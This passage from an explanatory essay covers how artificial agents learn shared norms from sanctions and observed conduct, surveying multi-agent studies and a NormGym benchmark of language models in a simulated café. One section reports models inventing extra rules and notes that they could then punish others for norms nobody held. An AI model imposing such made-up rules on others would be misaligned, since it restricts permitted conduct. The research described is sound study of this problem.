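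Powerful agents may also shape the norm for their own benefit. Hadfield and Weingast consider adding a third buyer, a peasant, to a model in which a boycott by two elite buyers is enough to deter the seller. The shared classification can then ignore wrongs against the peasant, though it would have to protect the peasant too if the boycott needed the peasant's help. Agreement gives agents influence in proportion to how much the others need them, which may have little to do with fairness. Boella and van der Torre (2007) also recognise, in *Power in Norm Negotiation*, that power can affect how norms are negotiated.

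A formula can still be captured, since the powerful may have written it, but it makes some abuses easier to expose. If the marketplace suspends a small trader for sending 19 messages and ignores a large one that sends 20, anybody can compare the two cases with the rule. With a vague standard and a friendly panel, the large trader can more easily get a ruling that its messages are different.

Finally, the agents may never agree. In Boella and van der Torre's negotiation, a single rejection defeats a proposal, and an agent can break off the talks on its turn to propose. If every trader had to accept a new definition of spam, the spammers could block it. A group therefore needs a default for undecided cases. Allowing new kinds of message until the group forbids them gives those who profit from them a reason to delay, while forbidding them until the group allows them lets established traders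 use delay to keep out new competitors. Majority voting and arbitration make deadlock less likely, but they impose the result on those who disagree.

### A formula that stays open to challenge

A mixed model can keep most of the formula's advantages. It uses a formula to record what the group has agreed so far and to decide ordinary cases automatically. Agents can challenge the results, and a procedure settles the challenges and updates the formula.

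On the marketplace, the spam formula might check 100,000 messages a day automatically. A member who receives one of the bicycle messages can challenge the formula's result that it was lawful, and the panel then hears the case. If the panel decides that unrequested advertising is spam whatever its length or wording, the marketplace amends the formula, announces the change, and applies it to messages sent from the next day. Each verdict includes the version of the formula in force when the trader acted.

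The challenge is essential because applying a precise formula doesn't reveal that a case is one its authors never considered. The formula permits the bicycle messages just as it permits a question to a friend, so somebody has to notice that the answer seems wrong. The model is therefore weakest for acts that few people see, or whose victims don't know they have been harmed.

Challenges also have to be limited. Hadfield and Weingast show that punishers need a standard to stay stable for longer than potential violators do. The seller needs to know only which rules apply to its next delivery. A buyer that joins a boycott gives up profit now in return for years of better treatment, so it will join only if it expects the standard to last. If any trader could reopen any question at any time, fewer agents would enforce the answers. A group might therefore require new evidence or a new kind of case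 before it reopens a settled question.

The right balance between formula and process depends on the norm. A speed limit or a cap on emissions rarely produces unclear cases, so a formula with an occasional revision is enough. Rules against spam or deception need a working procedure for deciding unclear cases from the start. Where an error would be catastrophic, a group may prefer a blunt formula that forbids some harmless acts, because settling the norm's meaning one case at a time would risk such an error.

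Defenders of either view can claim the mixed model, because it can be described as a formula that the group sometimes revises or as a process of agreement that records what was agreed. The difference between the views matters when the formula differs from the group's expectations. Bicchieri describes a culture where the law forbids bribing officials but people widely offer and tolerate bribes. The legal formula correctly identifies each bribe as illegal, but it is a poor guide to whether somebody will offer one or whether anyone will object. Predicting that requires knowing what people expect of one another.

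If traders on the marketplace routinely send unrequested advertisements, expect others to do the same, and never object, the formula prohibiting them no longer records what the traders agree on. The group can enforce the formula anyway, repeal it, or try to restore the old expectations. A program that checks only whether messages satisfy the formula will report many violations, but it cannot determine which option the group should choose.

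## Can agents learn a shared reading of a norm from sanctions?

A newcomer to the online marketplace can read its ban on spam, but the wording may not match what the group punishes. The newcomer has to learn what the group punishes from what other traders do and what happens to them afterwards. If all members drew the same lesson from the same sanctions, a group could reach a shared reading of its norms without a vote or an arbitrator.

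### Telling two norms apart

Suppose a new delivery robot starts work in the office building without a copy of the rules. It notices that other robots keep out of the corridor beside the laboratory during tests. This could be explained by a narrow norm that forbids robots to use the corridor during tests, or by a broad norm that forbids them to use it at any time. Both norms forbid the same acts during a test, so the new robot has to watch the corridor between tests to tell them apart.

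What it can learn from a sanction depends on how reliably the group punishes. Suppose that enforcers sanction half of all violations, and that every trip also carries a 2 percent chance of an unprovoked sanction. For a robot that uses the corridor between tests, the chance of a sanction is

- 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51 under the broad norm;
- 0.02 under the narrow norm.

The newcomer should therefore multiply the odds of the broad norm by 0.51 / 0.02 = 25.5 after a sanction, and by 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5 after a trip through the corridor that nobody sanctions. One sanction outweighs at most four unpunished trips.

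When enforcement is rare, an unpunished trip is much weaker evidence against the broad norm. If enforcers sanctioned only a tenth of violations, each unpunished trip would lower the odds of the broad norm by 10 percent, and it would take 17 of them to cancel the evidence from one sanction. If enforcers sanctioned every violation, a single unpunished trip would rule out the broad norm.

Conduct is evidence too. Suppose that robots with a free choice use the corridor on 80 percent of trips, because it is shorter. Suppose also that 90 percent of robots obey whatever norm is in force, while the rest choose as if there were none. Under the broad norm, robots would then use the corridor on only 8 percent of trips. The table combines both kinds of evidence:

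| What the newcomer sees between tests | Chance under the narrow norm | Chance under the broad norm | Effect on the odds of the broad norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot takes the longer route, no sanction | 19.6% | 90.2% | × 4.6 |
| A robot uses the corridor, sanction | 1.6% | 4.1% | × 2.55 |
| A robot uses the corridor, no sanction | 78.4% | 3.9% | × 0.05 |

A robot taking the longer route is stronger evidence for the broad norm than a robot being sanctioned in the corridor, because the sanction supports the norm but the robot's choice of the corridor counts against it. If the newcomer starts with even odds on the broad norm, seeing three robots take the longer route raises them to 97 to 1. One unpunished trip through the corridor then lowers them to about 5 to 1.

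Avoidance counts as evidence only when the avoided option was attractive. If free robots used the corridor on 5 percent of trips, each trip by the longer route would raise the odds of the broad norm by only about 5 percent. The calculation also treats each robot's choice as independent. If robots follow the one in front, three longer trips are hardly better evidence than one.

### Norms from avoided routes

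An observer can sometimes identify norms without seeing any sanctions. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, a paper they first presented in 2013, describe a method for groups that mostly comply. The observer needs to know the plans available to other agents, such as the possible routes between two cities. It then works as follows:

1. It watches an agent's actions and works out the agent's goal and plan.
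2. It generates the other plans that would have reached the same goal.
3. Anything that appears only in the unused plans becomes a candidate prohibition.
4. Anything that agents do every time they pursue that goal remains a candidate obligation.

Suppose a traveller goes from Aberdeen to Paris through Amsterdam, although they could have gone through London. "Do not pass through London" becomes a candidate norm. The basic method permanently discards this candidate if even one traveller goes through London, so a single violation can hide a real norm. A second version counts the cases for and against each candidate and compares their ratio with a threshold. If 18 trips avoided London and 2 went through it, the ratio would be 9, and the prohibition would survive a threshold of 5.

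The method can mistake habits and constraints for norms. Travellers may avoid London because it is expensive, or always pass through a station because no other route exists. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge both problems and leave a detailed evaluation to future work.

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) combine conduct with sanctions in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, and the corridor calculation follows their method. An observer starts with a list of candidate norms and updates the odds of each against the hypothesis that there are no norms. They tested the method on agents moving through a random network of 35 places, under norms such as "never visit this place" or "after this place, go to that one next". The observer then used the 18 most likely norms to choose its own plans.

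The table compares the method's results after 20 observations with those of an earlier method that relies on sanctions and those of Oren and Meneguzzi's method. In each cell, the first figure is the share of the observer's chosen plans that complied, and the second is the share of compliant plans that the observer recognised as compliant.

| Chance that an observed agent ignored the norms | Both kinds of evidence | Sanctions | Conduct |
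|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The older methods failed because they inferred so many norms that hardly any plan seemed lawful. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to these methods, because the true norms came from the language that the new method uses. Even with the new method, the observer broke a norm in more than a third of its plans.

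Enforcement in these tests was also close to perfect. Enforcers saw 99 percent of violations and sanctioned 99 percent of those, so an unpunished violation cut a norm's odds about fiftyfold, compared with twofold in the corridor. When observed agents ignored the norms 30 percent of the time, seeing sanctions made the observer's plans more compliant but led it to reject more lawful plans. (The paper's conclusion contradicts its results here, stating that sanctions substantially improved the second measure.)

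A finite list of candidates may not include the real norm. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms, and searches them by repeatedly changing part of a candidate at random. Each extra clause lowers a norm's initial probability, so the method favours simpler norms. In a simulation of a robot arm sorting coloured blocks, the search found the norm the robot was following.

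### Assuming that the rules are shared

The observers in these studies stand outside the group, but in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), the learner takes part. The agents pick apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. A learner considers 68 possible norms, such as "cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30 percent dirty". It assumes that all agents share the same norms and that the others already know them, so it can pool evidence from the whole group without working out what each agent believes. The experiments have no sanctions, and learners comply because the designers gave them a reason to.

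A learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms. After 300 steps, it had found 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the norms it believed in were real, or roughly four correct norms and nine wrong ones. Some of the wrong norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, some learners concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, because cleaning kept it from getting that dirty and so they never saw anyone move under that condition.

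The learner made the opposite mistake with a norm that was hard to obey. Farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant chasing the cleaner around the map, and they often failed. The learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. It could not distinguish agents that tried and failed to pay from agents that had no duty to pay.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then regularly replaced agents with newcomers to see whether norms would survive. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a newcomer often had only one agent to learn from. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, and they often gave up on an obligation halfway through, which left others with less to observe.

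In a final experiment, three learners began with no established norms. Each tried out possible norms at random, the others took its behavior as evidence that those norms existed, and over time all three came to believe in the same ones. Many of these norms served no purpose. The learners' beliefs about which norms existed were false at first and became true because all three came to share them.

### Learning to sanction like the group

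Designers can't make every agent in an open system want to comply, so a group may also need members who are willing to sanction. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from one another what to sanction. Each agent trains its own classifier on all the sanctions in the group and on the occasions when an agent could have sanctioned but did not. The agent receives a bonus for sanctioning conduct that its classifier predicts the group will punish, and a penalty twice as large for sanctioning anything else.

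In one game, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster it grows, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half of the agents get twice as much from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Everyone would rather eat than plant. Agents sanction one another with a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps, and a target hit again soon afterwards loses 10 points.

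Over 20 runs, agents with the classifier planted more of a single colour than ordinary learning agents, and they earned more reward even after deducting losses from sanctions. They sanctioned about as often as the ordinary agents, so the improvement must have come from aiming sanctions differently. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, they sanctioned more often and earned more reward than the ordinary agents.

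The classifier amplifies whatever the group happens to punish early on. Some groups planted blue berries at the start by chance, learned to punish agents that planted other colours, and kept planting blue, although every agent would have been better off with red or green.

Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the design in the pollution game, running each version ten times:

- **Private sanctions.** When agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, they did better than ordinary agents but worse than agents that saw every sanction.
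- **Continued learning.** The standard version stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When training continued, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell.

The reason for that fall is uncertain. One possibility is that when a norm succeeds and agents stop doing what the group punishes, the classifier gets no new examples of the behavior and gradually stops predicting the group's disapproval, so the behavior returns. Another is that agents still exploring at random kept punishing cooperative agents, and the classifier was trained on those mistaken punishments.

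### Pointless rules as practice

Rules that come up often could help sustain enforcement. In *Legible Normativity*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) argue that "silly rules", which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare, make a normative system more robust. If violations of an important norm are rare, a newcomer may wait a long time to find out whether the group still enforces it. A rule such as a dress code gives the group a chance every day to show that it punishes violations.

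Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a second benefit. Eight agents at a time collect berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, reduces the value of later berries to 1 point. The delay makes it hard for agents to learn which berry harmed them.

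Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a colour change that the other agents see. An agent gains 15 points for punishing a marked agent and loses 20 for punishing an unmarked one. The punished agent loses 35 in either case.

The taboo on poison raised the group's total earnings, because an immediate punishment is easier to learn from than a delayed illness. Adding the pointless taboo raised them further. Recognising and punishing a marked agent is the same skill whichever berry it ate, so the extra rule gave agents more practice. Once the group punished reliably, its members learned faster to avoid the poison.

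The benefit probably depends on the setting. Berries were plentiful, so agents lost little by avoiding a harmless kind. They also had to learn to punish from scratch. A group that already enforced its norms well would still give something up to follow the pointless rule, but would gain less from it. The marks were also always correct, so agents practised punishing real violations and never had to decide whether one had occurred.

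### Language models in an unfamiliar café

These experiments used small learners that began with no social knowledge. Language models have the opposite problem, because they already know so many human norms that a test of familiar ones may measure only their memory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, avoid this by making up 50 arbitrary norms. They fall into four groups:

- **Access** (12 norms), such as leaving only by the bottom door.
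- **Procedure** (11 norms), such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** (16 norms), such as queuing in a zigzag.
- **Allocation** (11 norms), such as using the door assigned to one's shirt colour.

A newcomer enters a simulated café with other agents, between six and ten in all. It has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Nobody tells it the norm, but whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step. One of the other agents always ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to watch. The newcomer earns 10 points for each errand and loses 20 for each violation it commits.

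After 200 steps, the newcomer's written belief about the norm is fixed, and testing begins. For each norm, Li and colleagues ran three tests in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. In every test, the shortest path to the goals breaks the norm, so a newcomer can't comply by luck. The newcomer passes only if it finishes both errands without a violation.

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
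|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| A trial-and-error learner, trained separately on each norm | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| The best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7 percent of the errands in the café, so the errands themselves were not the main difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it knew the norm, which means most of its failures came from not having learned it. Most of what the stronger models learned also applied outside the café, since their scores fell only a little in new places. The trial-and-error learner seems to have memorised safe routes, which were useless elsewhere.

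For the human figure, Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts, and the best will usually be well above the typical one. The figure shows that people can solve these tasks, but not how far the models are behind an ordinary person. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also since released stronger models than those tested.

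Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, the models believed in too many norms. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 percent had no basis in the real norm, and another 29 percent only repeated the model's instructions. In one case, it correctly described how to queue but added an exit route and several no-go areas that did not exist. A cautious newcomer can follow such extra rules without much harm, but if it also sanctioned others, it would punish them for breaking norms that nobody else recognised.

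The models did not just copy what other agents did. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of them. In one of the other two, it took the pauses as a sign of queuing rules and missed the real norm, which concerned a door.

### Learning from other agents' sanctions

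The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after compliant conduct. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that it had to keep its distance from agents in other social groups, even though other agents made 173 moves in that time that contradicted the belief and went unsanctioned. Enforcement in NormGym never fails, so a learner that knew this could have rejected the belief after one such move. The model revised the belief only after it was sanctioned itself.

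A newcomer that learns only from the sanctions it receives has to break every norm at least once, which is a drawback when violations do harm. People in the study reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

Part of the models' difficulty may come from how the test presented sanctions. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions in words and showed other agents' sanctions as crosses in the picture. The memory covered the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps on which the newcomer had been sanctioned. A fairer comparison would describe and store everyone's sanctions in the same way.

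Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill. They took a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and gave it practice on 33 of the norms, then tested it in the café on the other 17:

| Training | Success on new norms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% |
| Choosing a compliant move | 2.0% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choosing compliant moves and judging others' moves | 13.7% |

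Combining the two tasks worked best, but its 13.7 percent success rate represents only seven successes in 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms. The trained models still barely changed their beliefs after watching others. These results are weak evidence about whether the same training would help a larger model.

### What convergence shows

Agents that end up sanctioning the same acts share a classification, which is enough to coordinate punishment but doesn't guarantee that the norm is useful. The blue-berry groups converged on a norm that was worse for every member than another available norm, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents converged on many norms that did nothing. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that, in some games, their design might select only harmful or unfair norms.

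Agreement about past cases also doesn't guarantee agreement about new ones. If no robot has used the corridor between tests, two observers can agree about every sanction they have seen while one thinks the norm is narrow and the other thinks it is broad. They will discover the difference only when a robot uses the corridor between tests. NormGym's evaluations in new places address this problem for one newcomer joining an established group. A further experiment could train several newcomers separately and check whether they judge new cases the same way.

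Wrong sanctions can also teach a wrong norm. Suppose that only the narrow norm is in force, but enforcers often think that a test is running when it isn't, and so sanction 20 percent of lawful trips through the corridor. The newcomer still assumes that unprovoked sanctions follow 2 percent of trips. For every ten trips that it sees, two bring a sanction and eight do not. If it considers only the sanctions, it multiplies the odds of the broad norm by

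25.5² × 0.5⁸ ≈ 2.5

After 50 trips, the newcomer's odds are more than 100 to 1 in favour of a norm that doesn't exist. More evidence makes the mistake worse whenever enforcers wrongly sanction more than about 18 percent of lawful trips. If the newcomer knew the true error rate, each sanction would multiply the odds by only 3, and ten trips would reduce the odds to about a thirtieth.

Conduct offers some protection, because robots that keep using the corridor are strong evidence against the broad norm. But the protection may not last, because robots that are wrongly sanctioned have a reason to avoid the corridor, and their avoidance then looks like evidence for the broad norm. If newcomers then sanction others for using the corridor, they add more false evidence, although each is only repeating what it learned from earlier sanctions.

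Eventually everyone avoids the corridor and punishes those who don't, so the broad norm is in force. Calling this a mistake requires a standard other than the group's own sanctions, such as a written rule or the reason for having the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have no such standard, because in their model a violation is whatever the group tends to punish.

### Hidden acts and disputed verdicts

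Most of these experiments leave out the hardest parts of enforcement. In NormGym, everyone sees every act and sanction, and the sanctions are always correct. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners also see everything. Cranefield and colleagues allow enforcers to miss violations, but their observer sees each stretch of an agent's path without gaps.

Two of the designs include partial observation. In the berry-planting game, agents can see only part of the field, but each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and can turn grey after eating. Others can therefore punish it for something they didn't see. Köster and colleagues' marks work similarly. These results apply where violations leave reliable traces, so they don't cover a newcomer that sees a robot fined at the lift and doesn't know whether the fine was for using the corridor, driving too fast or blocking the door.

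There is even less evidence about disputes. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had conflicting interests, since half preferred red berries and half preferred green, yet many groups settled on one colour. Public sanctions can therefore help settle a conflict over which standard to adopt. The benefit was smaller in the version with private sanctions, which is the closest to private assessment, where each agent relies on its own evidence.

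None of the experiments has two established factions that enforce different readings of the same norm. Suppose that a building's staff sanction any robot whose front wheels cross the corridor's threshold, while its tenants sanction only robots that drive all the way in. A learner that assumes one shared norm will treat these sanctions as inconsistent enforcement of a single rule, and what it learns may depend on which faction patrols the corridor more often. It would do better to track who imposed each sanction. It could then learn that there are two readings and which faction holds each, though it would still have to decide which one to follow. Cranefield and colleagues propose something similar, which is to give less weight to agents that often sanction trustworthy ones.
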